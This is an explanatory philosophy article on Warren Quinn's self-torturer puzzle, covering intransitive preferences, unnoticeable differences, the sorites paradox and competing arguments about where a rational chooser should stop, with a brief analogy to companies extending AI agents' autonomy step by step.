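# The self-torturer puzzle and the step-by-step granting of autonomy to AI

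## What is the puzzle of the self-torturer?

The puzzle of the self-torturer is a thought experiment about what makes a person's preferences and decisions rational. Someone accepts a long series of payments, each in return for a rise in electric current too small to feel. Every step looks like a good bargain, but the series ends in agony. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the American philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) asked what a rational person would do in that position, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

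### The offer

Quinn imagines a medical device that passes electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0, where the device is off, up to 1,000. Neighbouring settings differ so little that the wearer cannot feel the change from one to the next. A person whom Quinn calls the self-torturer agrees to wear a portable version on the following terms, which appear in full in the reprint of Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994):

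- The dial starts at 0.
- At the start of each week he may try out and compare different settings. The dial then goes back to where it stood.
- After the trial he can either stay put or advance the dial by one setting. He may advance only one setting a week.
- He may never turn the dial back.
- Each advance earns him $10,000.

Reaching the highest setting takes 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, and earns him $10 million. By then he is in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. Stephen White (2015) argues in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that a thousand unnoticeable increases can add up to something this bad because the device hurts its wearer constantly for the rest of his life. The pain can therefore ruin those years without being especially intense at any one moment.

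The terms of the puzzle rule out ignorance and weakness of will as easy explanations of why the self-torturer ends up badly off. In the first week he can turn the dial to 1,000 and feel it, so he knows what lies ahead. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, collects Quinn's assumptions and notes that nothing prevents him from stopping wherever he decides to stop. He is fully informed, he acts rationally, and he knows that he will go on doing so. His tastes stay the same throughout, and only his liking for money and his dislike of pain bear on the decision.

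### How two ordinary preferences form a circle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes preferring one option to another to mean judging it more desirable or more worth choosing. The self-torturer's options are the settings at which he could stop for good. The puzzle arises from two claims about his preferences, which Budolfson (2024) states in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. The self-torturer prefers *n* + 1 to *n* for every setting *n* below 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

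Neither preference looks odd on its own. Setting 301 feels just like setting 300 and comes with another $10,000, so there seems to be no reason to stop at 300. And most people would turn down any fortune that came with lifelong agony.

The trouble starts when one puts them together. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Taller than" is transitive: if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. Suppose that the self-torturer's preferences worked the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) follows the consequences up the dial. He prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, so he would have to prefer 2 to 0. He prefers 3 to 2, so he would have to prefer 3 to 0. Nothing interrupts this reasoning before the top of the dial, where he would have to prefer 1,000 to 0. In fact he prefers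 0 to 1,000. His preferences are therefore not transitive. They are cyclic, meaning that they run in a circle. With "<" for "is less preferred than", they look like this:

0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

Such a person has no ranking of the settings from best to worst. For every setting, he prefers some other one, so he has no best setting to aim for.

The self-torturer's preferences conflict with the most widely used theory of rational decision. Economists and philosophers commonly represent what a person values by numbers called utilities, with a higher number for an option that the person values more. When the number of options is finite, such numbers exist only if the person can compare every pair of options and the comparisons are transitive. If *u*(*n*) is the utility of stopping at setting *n*, the self-torturer's step-by-step preferences require *u*(1) to exceed *u*(0), *u*(2) to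 exceed *u*(1), and so on, so *u*(1,000) must exceed *u*(0). But he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, which requires *u*(0) to exceed *u*(1,000), so no assignment of utilities can represent all his preferences.

Standard choice theory is the view that rational preferences are transitive and that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an option with a three-in-four chance of an outcome worth 1, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 0.75. Probability matters little in Quinn's story, because the self-torturer knows what he gets at each setting. His difficulty is that he has no utilities to use in the calculation.

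Some of his preferences are also vague. A word is vague if it has borderline cases and no known sharp boundary. "Heap" is an example, because no single grain of wheat seems to turn a pile that is not a heap into one that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces the resulting paradox back to the fourth century BC. Something similar happens when the self-torturer compares each setting with 0. He is clearly better off at a low setting, where he is rich and hardly hurting, and clearly worse off near the top. Yet in the passage that Portmore reproduces, Quinn holds that no amount of testing would reveal a first setting that the self-torturer likes less than 0, or even a first setting at which the comparison becomes unclear. He can therefore learn what every setting feels like from the weekly trials and still not find a boundary at which to stop.

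### Three claims that standard choice theory cannot accept together

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, state the challenge as a set of three plausible claims:

1. Offered any single pair of neighbouring settings in isolation, the self-torturer would always take the higher setting and the money.
2. At some setting in the series he would prefer to be back at 0, and would even pay extra to get there.
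3. These preferences are not irrational, either one by one or all together.

Anyone who accepts all three seems committed to saying that preferences can be rational without being transitive, which standard choice theory rules out. Defenders of the theory can consistently reply that the self-torturer is irrational. The case still challenges them because he wants what nearly everyone wants, and so does not seem irrational.

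A defender would most naturally attack the third claim, because anyone can stipulate a character who chooses as the first two describe. Tenenbaum and Raffman expect a few forms of attack. One defender might declare non-transitive preferences irrational and leave it there, a response that they call obstinate and that explains nothing. Another might argue that the self-torturer's preferences only resemble those of ordinary people. A third might accept that ordinary people have such preferences but attribute them to some bias or illusion. Budolfson sets out a more developed defence, in which a rational person would reach a setting where the next $10,000 was no longer worth the next bit of pain, so the preference for one more step could not rationally hold at every setting. Quinn thought the question was how the self-torturer should act on the preferences he has, so telling him to acquire better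 ones was beside the point.

Critics of standard choice theory who reject transitivity still need to explain what the self-torturer should do. Even if cyclic preferences can be rational, he must decide each week whether to turn the dial. He would never choose setting 1,000 if he could choose once among all 1,001 settings, but he ends up there by following his preference between neighbouring settings every week.

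### Why a single step differs from a series

Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer with an amnesiac one, who forgets each earlier stage as soon as it is over. The amnesiac believes, with good reason, that his pain comes from an accidental injury, and he has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money each time and also ends in agony, but it is hard to accuse him of irrationality along the way, since as far as he knew, he was trading an unnoticeable change for a large payment. The original self-torturer turned the dial through the same settings, but he knew he was in a series, and he does seem to have been irrational.

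Tenenbaum and Raffman draw from such cases a principle they call Non-Segmentation. Under this principle, a rational self-torturer who faces the whole series must stop before the last setting. He may take the money if he faces any one step as a one-off choice between two adjacent settings, with no further offers to follow.

Tenenbaum and Raffman support the second half with the example of Barry, who has chronic back pain. His pain happens to be as bad as the pain at a setting where he ought to have stopped if he had been wearing Quinn's device. Trustworthy researchers offer him a large sum to take a single injection that will make his back worse by too little for him to notice. Barry knows that a long course of injections would leave him wishing he had never begun, but the researchers want to give him only one. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he is permitted to accept, and arguably required to,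 regardless of whether he should stop at the same level of pain in the series.

Standard choice theory rules this out. If stopping at 300 and stopping at 301 each have a fixed utility, the one with the higher utility is the better place to stop, whatever offers came before or could come after. White concludes that defenders of the theory have to reject Non-Segmentation. He adds that rejecting it means denying that there is a puzzle, because the puzzle exists only if it makes sense to prefer the next setting at every point. A defender can reply that this intuition is exactly what is in dispute. Non-Segmentation is therefore a weak argument against standard choice theory, but a useful test of other solutions. If a solution implies that the self-torturer should stop at 300 because 301 is simply worse, it also implies that Barry should refuse the injection.

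### What a solution has to explain

Nobody doubts that the self-torturer should, roughly, advance at least a few times, make a good deal of money, and stop before the pain gets too bad. White separates three questions that this advice leaves open.

The practical problem is how to pick a stopping point, or at least how to avoid ending in unacceptable pain. A second problem is to explain why it is irrational to go all the way to 1,000. Each week the self-torturer had what Quinn calls "a clear and repeatable reason" to advance, and if he acted on a good reason every time, it is hard to say what his mistake was. The third problem is to explain why it is not irrational to stop earlier. If he stops at 300, with $3 million and a bearable level of pain, he turns down another $10,000 for a change that he would not feel.

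An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. A self-torturer who picked a number between 200 and 400 at random and stopped there might do very well in practice, but he couldn't explain why he turned down the next payment. Quinn proposes that he form a reasonable plan at the start and keep to it, which gives him both a stopping point and a reason to respect it.

### The puzzle in ordinary life

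Quinn thought that the self-torturer's predicament also arises in ordinary life. "Most of us are like him in one way or another," he wrote, in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes. People enjoy eating and also care how they look. One more bite gives pleasure and makes no visible difference, but very many bites together do make one. He suggested that the same may be true of pleasant puffs of smoking and lung cancer, and of pleasurable moments of idleness and a wasted life.

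White adds the example of a doughnut shop on the way to the train. On any given morning, however many doughnuts he has eaten before, one more will make practically no difference to his health. Portmore adds an example that does not involve selfishness. A government official is deciding how many citizens must cut their carbon emissions. She would always rather order one fewer person to do so, but she would rather order everyone than nobody.

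These examples make it hard to dismiss the self-torturer's preferences as freakish, but they match his circumstances less closely. A dieter can lose weight again, and a smoker cannot experience lung cancer before deciding whether to have the next cigarette. In Quinn's case, the self-torturer knows exactly what the later settings feel like and can never turn the device back down.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. Its autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval, including how long it may work, what it may access and how much may be at stake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer periods than before.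 A company that extends autonomy a little at a time, and gains commercially at each step, might be in a position like the self-torturer's. No single extension seems to add much danger, but together they could amount to an arrangement the company would have refused if someone had proposed it all at once.

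## Can a step too small to feel still do harm?

The self-torturer cannot feel the difference between any two adjacent settings on the dial, yet setting 0 is painless and setting 1,000 is agony. If no step makes him feel worse, it is hard to see where the agony comes from. The usual answer is that people fail to notice small but real differences, and that these add up. If so, some steps make him worse off without his feeling it, and his reason for taking the money every week is weaker than it looks.

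### How differences go unnoticed

Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, give the example of someone choosing beige paint for a kitchen. The first colour chip looks the same as the second, and the second looks the same as the third, but the first and third look different. So being indistinguishable does not seem to be transitive.

Limited powers of perception would explain this. Suppose an observer cannot detect any change smaller than ε. If an object changes by ¾ε, and then by another ¾ε, the observer sees neither change as it happens. But the object now differs from its original state by 1½ε, which is enough to see. Similarly, suppose the self-torturer can feel a difference only between dial settings at least ten apart. He cannot tell 300 from 301, but he can tell 300 from 310, and the dial has room for a hundred such differences in a row.

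"Feels the same" can mean that a person notices no difference between two experiences, or that the experiences really are alike. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) that being really alike must be transitive. If setting 0 felt exactly like 1, 1 exactly like 2, and so on to the top, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000. It doesn't, so at least one setting must feel different from its neighbour, and 301 may hurt more than 300 even though the self-torturer cannot tell.

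The self-torturer may be able to detect a difference between two settings that feel the same by comparing each with a third. If he can feel only differences of ten settings or more, he can tell 310 from 300 but not from 301. Settings 300 and 301 therefore differ in some way, even though he cannot feel the difference when he compares them directly. He could make these comparisons in his weekly trials.

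A commenter on Chappell's post objected that Quinn meant his chooser to fail this test too, and that one could always make the steps smaller. But smaller steps would not help if every comparison had a fixed result. Suppose the self-torturer compares each setting in turn with 0. He cannot tell 0 from itself but can tell 1,000 from 0, so some setting must be the first that he can tell from 0. He cannot tell the setting just below it from 0, so comparison with 0 distinguishes these two neighbours, however fine the dial.

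It is less clear that an indirect difference is a difference in pain. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that two experiences have the same quality only if no third experience matches one but not the other. *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff, 1997) recounts an objection from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who imagined someone whose eyesight is so poor that they can tell only four positions apart. On Goodman's criterion, this person would experience infinitely many positions, which seems wrong. A defender of Quinn could likewise say that the third setting shows only how 300 and 301 compare with other settings, not that 301 hurts more.

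### Counting the labels

The argument from comparisons with 0 works only if a person gives the same answer every time. *Three papers on phenomenal sorites*, a University of Texas dissertation, challenges that assumption in the case of colours. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, make use of the variation instead. Their argument, as Tenenbaum and Raffman set it out, has five steps:

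1. The self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders. Each time he labels what he feels as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then gets a record of how often he used each label at each setting.
2. The two ends of the dial clearly feel different, so their label frequencies differ. If every setting had the same frequencies as its neighbour, the two ends would have the same frequencies too. Some neighbours must therefore differ.
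3. At one setting, for example, he might choose "moderately painful" in 3.7% of the trials and "slightly painful" in all the others. At the next setting, the share of "moderately painful" might be 4%.
4. It would be unreasonable of him not to treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts more. He should therefore expect more pain there.
5. Since he cares about pain, he should count the extra expected pain as a cost. He prefers 0 to the top settings whatever they pay, so at some point the money must stop making up for the pain.

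The argument depends mostly on its second step. Being indistinguishable may not be transitive, but having equal frequencies is, because equality between numbers is transitive. As an example of the fourth step, if "slightly painful" is scored as 2 and "moderately painful" as 4, the expected score rises from 2.074 at the lower setting to 2.080 at the higher one, which is a tiny but nonzero difference.

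The self-torturer would find this difference hard to detect in practice. By common statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), he would have to label each of the two settings about 64,000 times to tell 3.7% from 4%. But he doesn't need to find such a pair, because he can work out before any trial that some exist.

The argument also does not contradict Quinn's assumption that the self-torturer cannot tell neighbouring settings apart. Farkas quotes a definition from Raffman on which two objects are discriminable only if people always judge them different when comparing them in the same context. Two settings whose labels differ only three times in a thousand are far from discriminable in this sense.

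Arntzenius and McCarthy apply their reasoning to moral puzzles about harms spread thinly over many people. Derek Parfit's "Harmless Torturer", which Edmonds (2025) describes, is one such puzzle.

### What the average step costs

One can reach a similar conclusion without any labels. Let *p*(*n*) be the pain at setting *n*, on a scale that runs from 0 at the bottom of the dial to 100 at the top. The pain that a step adds is *p*(*n* + 1) − *p*(*n*). If one adds up all 1,000 steps, the settings in between cancel out:

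[*p*(1) − *p*(0)] + [*p*(2) − *p*(1)] + … + [*p*(1,000) − *p*(999)] = *p*(1,000) − *p*(0) = 100

The average harm per step is therefore 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1, so at least one step must do at least that much harm.

The payments can go on the same scale. Suppose that $10 million is worth 60 to the self-torturer. The average step then gives him 0.06 and takes away 0.1, a net loss of 0.04, so at least one step must make him worse off. The same is true with any other numbers, as long as gains and losses add up and taking all the steps is worse for him than staying at 0.

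This doesn't show which step it is. Every step might do 0.1 units of harm, or 900 steps might do none and the other 100 might do 1 unit each. A few steps might even ease the pain. The self-torturer has to decide about a particular step, such as the one from 300 to 301, and he cannot work out how much harm it does from the average. Nor does the average show whether there is a best place to stop.

The calculation also assumes that each setting has a definite amount of pain, and that pain and money can be measured on one scale. People who think cyclic preferences can be rational may reject those assumptions. For those who accept them, 0.1 need not be trivial. Chappell points out that an increase in pain too small to notice may still be large when its duration is counted, and the self-torturer can never turn the dial back.

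### Does pain matter if nobody notices it?

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the label frequencies may be irrelevant to what the self-torturer cares about, which may be only how he feels right now. He might use "moderately painful" slightly more often on other occasions, but it does not follow that he feels any difference at this moment.

Chappell argues that a similar suggestion leads to a contradiction. If only noticeable differences mattered, the pain at each setting would be exactly as bad as the pain at the next. The pain at 1,000 would then be exactly as bad as the pain at 0, which it plainly isn't. This is a good argument if "exactly as bad as" is transitive. But someone who agrees with Quinn that rational preferences can run in a circle may doubt that too, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

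Tenenbaum and Raffman also argue that the puzzle does not depend on the steps being too small to feel. In their version each step pays $100,000, and they think most people would accept a slight, just noticeable increase in pain for that much money. These people would still choose poverty over lasting agony. A record of labels would not help here, because the self-torturer already knows that each step hurts a little more and still wants the money.

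Arntzenius and McCarthy anticipated this version and reply that money matters less to people the more of it they have, so a slight increase in pain will eventually outweigh another payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that this may happen too late, because by then the self-torturer might already be willing to give back all the money to return to 0. Whether it does depends on how quickly the pain builds up and how quickly extra money loses its value, and in many cases raising the payments could offset that loss.

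A defender of standard choice theory can still use the averaging argument. If the self-torturer's total gain starts out positive and ends up negative, it must have fallen at some step, whatever the payments were. Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer therefore succeeds only against the claim that the falling value of money solves the puzzle by itself. Anyone who rejects the averaging argument must deny that the value of a series is the sum of the values of its steps.

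Truly unfelt steps are harder to deal with. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends standard choice theory, but for most of the paper he sets aside whether the self-torturer can feel the steps. In the conclusion he admits that unfelt steps pose "trouble for any view". He reasons that pain is bad only because it feels bad, so if the self-torturer feels no worse at 301 than at 300, it is hard to see what could justify turning down $10,000. Elson calls the move to noticeable steps "a substantial weakening of the Puzzle". That move gives the self-torturer a small extra pain to weigh against the money, which he seems to lack when the steps are truly unfelt.

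### Is "feels the same as" transitive after all?

Elson traces the difficulty to the phenomenal sorites, a version of the heap paradox about how things appear. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, describes a row of thirty colour patches. Each patch looks the same as the next, but the first looks red and the last looks orange. It seems obvious that if two patches look the same and one looks red, the other does too. But applying this principle to each pair in turn implies that the last patch also looks red.

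In the heap puzzle, one can reject the principle that removing a single grain never matters. Graff's truism is harder to give up because it concerns patches whose appearance does not change at all. She keeps it and denies that such a row could exist. Her published paper, *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (Fara 2001), defends the conclusion that indistinguishability is transitive.

She argues that if an observer sees the patches in pairs, one pair after another, patch 15 may look slightly different beside patch 14 from how it looks beside patch 16. The observer therefore cannot conclude from such trials that a single, unchanging appearance matches both neighbours. The self-torturer's trials have the same weakness, because he can feel only one setting at a time.

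Graff also asks what it would be like to see a failure of transitivity all at once. She imagines an observer who cannot distinguish positions on a clock face less than 90° apart. A transparent red hand points to twelve, a yellow one to two and a blue one to four. The yellow hand would have to look like it was in the same place as each of the others, although those two look 120° apart. The observer would see orange where the yellow hand overlapped the red one and, in a different place, green where it overlapped the blue one. Graff thinks nobody could have such an experience. Ordinary people supposedly differ from this observer only in how small a difference they can see, so she concludes that their vision doesn't work this way either.

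Graff suggests that the hour hand of a real clock does change in appearance, even though it seems to stand still, and that people fail to notice. Similarly, a friend's lightened hair may look different all along, even if you notice only when she mentions it. Graff ends with two possibilities. Either no change ever looks truly continuous, and what seems smooth is a series of tiny jumps, or people can perceive differences no matter how small.

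Chuard and Corry think that the truism is compatible with failures of transitivity. Patches 5 and 7 can both match patch 6 but look different from each other, while all three look red. Graff needs only one visible break somewhere in the row of thirty to block the paradox. Chuard and Corry also maintain that some changes may be too small to affect experience at all through the normal working of the senses. They claim only that Graff has given no good reason to abandon the usual view, not that they have proved that transitivity fails. De Clercq and Horsten go further in *Perceptual indiscriminability* (2004) and defend a proof by the philosopher Crispin Wright that indistinguishability is not transitive. Pelling argues in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability* (2008) that the failure occurs whether perception is exact or not.

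Raffman, whom Chuard and Corry list among the few who resist the usual view, focuses on how people make the judgment. *Vagueness without paradox* (Raffman 1994) discusses fifty patches running from red to orange. A person who judges two neighbouring patches as a pair sees both as red, but may classify them differently when judging them one at a time. If pain works the same way, the outcome of the self-torturer's trials depends on how he runs them. He would keep finding the next setting no worse if he compared neighbours in pairs, but he would at some point change labels if he labelled the settings one by one, as Arntzenius and McCarthy propose.

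Whichever side is right about transitivity, at least one of the payments in Quinn's puzzle comes with more pain. If Graff is right about pain as well as colour, some step on the dial changes how the self-torturer feels, but he fails to notice. If her critics are right, he may be unable to detect a change at any single step, but Chappell's argument still implies that a change occurs at some step.

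Deutsch (2005) gives Quinn more support, arguing in *Intentionalism and intransitivity* that even having the same felt character is not transitive. If this holds for pain, every setting could really feel the same as the next, although the last is agony. No scale could then give two settings the same number if and only if they felt the same, because giving all neighbouring settings equal numbers would also give settings 0 and 1,000 equal numbers. The averaging argument would lose its starting point. The label frequencies would still differ, but the self-torturer could reply that they no longer measured a difference in how the settings feel.

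## Must there be a best place to stop?

If every setting causes a definite amount of pain, and the self-torturer can weigh pain against money, then at least one step on the dial leaves him worse off. Defenders of standard choice theory go further and argue that he has a best setting, after which the steps are no longer worth taking, and that a rational self-torturer would stop there. In their view, he cannot rationally prefer one more step at every setting.

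### Why there should be a peak

Budolfson notes that the first steps up the dial make the self-torturer better off, because they bring money and hardly any pain. The last steps make him worse off, and at 1,000 he is worse off than he was at 0. Only money and pain account for these changes, so another $10,000 must outweigh the added pain at the bottom of the dial and be outweighed by it at the top. Somewhere in between is the first step at which the money does not outweigh the added pain. Budolfson calls the setting just before that step the optimum.

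The balance can shift for two reasons. Budolfson supposes that each step adds the same amount of pain but that each payment is worth less than the one before, because the self-torturer is getting richer. Elson instead supposes that every payment is worth the same but that each step adds more pain than the one before. At least one of these has to happen, because if every payment were worth the same and every step added the same amount of pain, either all the steps would be worth taking or none would.

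Economists reason in the same way about pollution. Allowing a little pollution benefits society because the activities that cause it are useful. Past some point, one more unit does more harm than good, and regulators try to set a pollution tax that brings pollution to that point. Budolfson suggests imagining that the self-torturer's pain comes from an inescapable pollutant that is slightly irritating at low concentrations and excruciating at high ones. His problem then looks like the textbook pollution problem, with one person in place of society.

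### Elson's model in numbers

Elson gives an example of such a peak. Each payment is worth 5 units to the self-torturer, so the money he has at setting *n* is worth 5*n*. The pain at setting *n* costs him about *e*^(0.286*n*) units, which means that it grows by about a third with every step. The net value of stopping at *n* is the difference:

*V*(*n*) = 5*n* − *e*^(0.286*n*)

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
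|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 40 | 9.9 | 30.1 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 12 | 60 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The step from 9 to 10 adds about 4.3 units of pain and 5 units of money, so it is worth taking. The step from 10 to 11 adds 5.8 units of pain for the same payment, so the self-torturer should stop at 10. By setting 16 he would rather have his old life back. (The formula gives 1 unit of pain even at setting 0. Subtracting it throughout would raise every net value by 1 and leave the peak at 10.)

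Elson chose these figures for convenience, and the number 10 has no special significance. Other figures would give a similar curve as long as the early steps bring gains, the late steps bring losses, and there are no jumps.

The curve is very flat near its peak. Stopping one step too early or too late loses less than 1 unit out of 32.5, and stopping anywhere from 8 to 12 gives almost nine-tenths of the maximum. On a dial as fine as Quinn's, the differences are tiny. If one stretches Elson's curve so that the peak falls at 300 instead of 10, the step from 300 to 301 adds 0.1667 units of value from money and subtracts 0.1675 for pain, a net loss of 0.0008. A self-torturer near the peak would find it very hard to tell whether the next step was a good one, even if there was a right answer.

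### What the argument assumes

The peak argument depends on giving each of the 1,001 settings a value, so that one must be the highest or several must tie. Quinn's supporters deny that the self-torturer's preferences supply such values. They can agree that he is much worse off at 1,000 than at 900 without agreeing that he is worse off at 1,000 than at 999, so they need not accept Budolfson's description of the last steps. The comparison with pollution doesn't settle this, because the textbook analysis also starts with a value for each level of pollution.

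The same disagreement came up in the comments on Chappell's 2011 post. Chappell had argued that if pain and wealth can be traded off exactly, some setting is objectively best, and the self-torturer is merely uncertain which one it is. Joe Rachiele sided with Quinn and replied that this changes the subject. He compared the proposal to solving the problem of induction by advising people to believe whatever statements about the future are true. Chappell answered that rationality involves more than acting on the preferences a person happens to have. If those preferences could not possibly match what is good for him, he should revise them, starting with his best guess about where the pain becomes too much.

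The argument also assumes that the steps get worse as they go on, which is not true of every series. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker who enjoys every cigarette equally and runs the same small, independent risk of cancer from each one. Earlier cigarettes do no lasting damage unless one of them causes cancer, so the smoker faces the same trade-off every time. If the first cigarette is worth the risk, so is the thousandth. Standard choice theory therefore allows only two policies, never smoking and always smoking, unless the smoker is exactly indifferent.

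Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to protect her health seems perfectly rational. In the example, she doesn't enjoy the first cigarettes more than the later ones. A defender could reply that real smokers do, which would restore a peak, but it is hard to see why a sensible person's choice to stop after a few should depend on that. The peak argument works best when harm builds up, as in Quinn's case, and is much weaker when each step is a separate gamble.

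### The heap paradox

Elson's curve has an exact peak because he put exact numbers into it. Few people could say whether another $10,000 is worth 5 or 5.3 units of pain to them, and their preferences may not settle the question. Elson thinks this vagueness explains why every step looks worth taking even though some are not.

He compares the self-torturer's reasoning to the heap (or sorites) paradox. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts with a heap of a million grains. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then after 999,999 removals the single remaining grain is a heap. Graff uses a thin man who weighs 100 pounds. If a thin man always stays thin when he gains an ounce, then this man will still be thin after 6,400 steps, when he has gained 400 pounds.

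The claim that one small step never changes whether a description applies is a tolerance principle. Most philosophers conclude from the paradox that such principles are false, however obvious they seem. Graff points out that rejecting the principle isn't a full solution, and one would still like to know why it seemed true and what happens at the boundary. Elson divides the answers into two broad groups:

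- **The boundary is unknown.** Some exact number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but nobody knows which number, and perhaps nobody could.
- **The boundary is unsettled.** The way people use the word "heap" has never fixed an exact number. Any way of making the word precise would put a boundary somewhere, so many philosophers in this group accept that there is a boundary, but deny that any particular number is definitely the right one.

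Both groups agree that the tolerance principle fails at some grain and that nobody can say which one. Not everyone accepts this, and Mahtani notes that many theories of vagueness require a radical rethink of classical logic. Elson admits that his defence depends on rejecting tolerance principles, but he considers that rejection very plausible and very widely accepted.

### A shepherd and his cairn

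The heap paradox is about whether a word applies, but Elson uses an example from the philosopher Richard Tuck to show how it can affect a decision. A shepherd wants to have built a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, by nightfall. Adding or removing one stone never seems to change whether a pile is a cairn. So he may as well rest for a few minutes before fetching the first stone, and then for a few minutes more. If he keeps reasoning like this, he never builds the cairn.

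Elson first gives the case exact numbers. A cairn takes 15 stones and is worth 200 units. Moving each stone takes half an hour, in which the shepherd, whom Elson calls John, could instead watch a television episode worth 4 units. John has ten hours, enough to move 20 stones. His best plan is to watch five episodes and then move 15 stones, giving up 15 episodes worth 60 units for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140. Each of the first five episodes leaves him better off by 4 units, but a sixth would leave time for only 14 stones, too few for the cairn. The claim that another episode is always worth it is therefore false at exactly one point, and a rational John stops watching when he reaches it.

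If "cairn" is vague, there is no known place in the series where the claim that another rest is better becomes false. But Elson only needs it to be false somewhere. Under standard choice theory, the shepherd should keep resting only if another rest is always the better option. It isn't, so following the theory need not leave him without a cairn for the night.

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell doubts that people have aims like the shepherd's. The shepherd wants something to guide him, and a pile of stones will either catch his eye later or be too small to notice. He does not care whether it counts as a "cairn". Similarly, someone who hopes for a restful night wants more rest, and every minute may help a little. Chappell allows for a few whimsical exceptions, such as a child on a first flight who wants to be inside a cloud. If Chappell is right, most cases like the shepherd's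 are ordinary trade-offs between things that come in degrees. Standard choice theory would then be easier to defend, because its defenders would not need a theory of vague words to explain why the shepherd should get up.

### Does the self-torturer face a heap?

Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipated the comparison with heaps and rejected it in a footnote. At each setting, the self-torturer must decide whether a small increase in pain is worth the payment, and Tenenbaum and Raffman think this trade-off makes the case puzzling. In a heap paradox about pain, he would instead be looking for the point where bearable pain becomes unbearable.

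Elson agrees that the self-torturer is not looking for the edge of "bearable", and adds that a rational self-torturer would stop long before reaching it. But comparisons can be vague too. The shepherd also compares extra rest with having one stone fewer, and his comparison is vague because the word "cairn" is vague. The self-torturer's comparison is vague without depending on a word like that. At first the next step up the dial is clearly worth taking, later it is unclear whether it is, and eventually it clearly isn't.

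Elson traces the remaining difference between the two cases to the kinds of desire involved. The shepherd's desire for a cairn is either satisfied or not, so once it is too late to build one, he may as well watch television for the rest of the day. The self-torturer wants less pain rather than more, and there is no threshold past which he stops wanting this, so if he has gone too far, going further only makes things worse.

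In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson objects that the self-torturer's reasoning does not depend on a chain of earlier steps, as reasoning in the heap paradox does. Near the middle of a series of shrinking piles, someone may have no reason to call the next pile a heap except that the previous one was. The self-torturer can see at any setting, without looking back, that he is being offered $10,000 for a change he will not feel. Asgeirsson concludes that one cannot reject the tolerance principle here without rejecting something the story stipulates. He adds that Elson's view oddly implies that the self-torturer should refuse to go from 999 to 1,000, the top of the dial, although he would feel no difference and would be $10,000 richer.

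This objection weakens Elson's explanation more than his conclusion. Elson suggests that each step seems worth taking because the unclear range may cover many settings, and it is hard to believe that any particular one is the turning point. This explains steps within the unclear range well, but it doesn't explain why the step from 999 to 1,000 still seems attractive, since on Elson's account that step is clearly bad.

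But Asgeirsson assumes that each step maximises utility, which Elson denies. If the settings have utilities at all, the steps cannot all increase utility while 1,000 remains worse than 0. The example at 999 is also most persuasive when the steps are unfelt, a version of the puzzle that Elson sets aside. If each step hurts noticeably, it is not odd to refuse more agony at the top of the dial. In Elson's model, even the step from 15 to 16 adds 24 units of pain for 5 units of money.

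### Picking a point in the borderline zone

Elson calls the range where the best setting might lie the borderline zone, and his model can show how such a zone arises. Suppose that nothing about the self-torturer settles whether a payment is worth 3 units to him, 8 units, or something in between. If it is worth 3 units, the best setting is setting 8, and if it is worth 8 units, the best is setting 12. Each setting from 8 to 12 is then best on some acceptable valuation, but none is best on all of them.

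Settings outside the zone are definitely not the best. Whatever value between 3 and 8 we give a payment, the self-torturer does better at 8 than at 7, and better at 12 than at 13. If he stops within the zone, it is unclear whether he has done the best he could. Elson thinks a rational person would prefer this to a choice that definitely falls short, so the self-torturer should pick a point in the zone. Elson compares the self-torturer to Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical example that starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

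In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), Elson applies this to himself. Offered £10,000 a step, he would stop at £50,000, with an occasional ache in his arm, but he thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable. He compares this to aiming for eight hours of sleep rather than seven hours and 55 minutes. People have reasons to aim for about eight hours, but those reasons are not precise enough to rule out a slightly different number.

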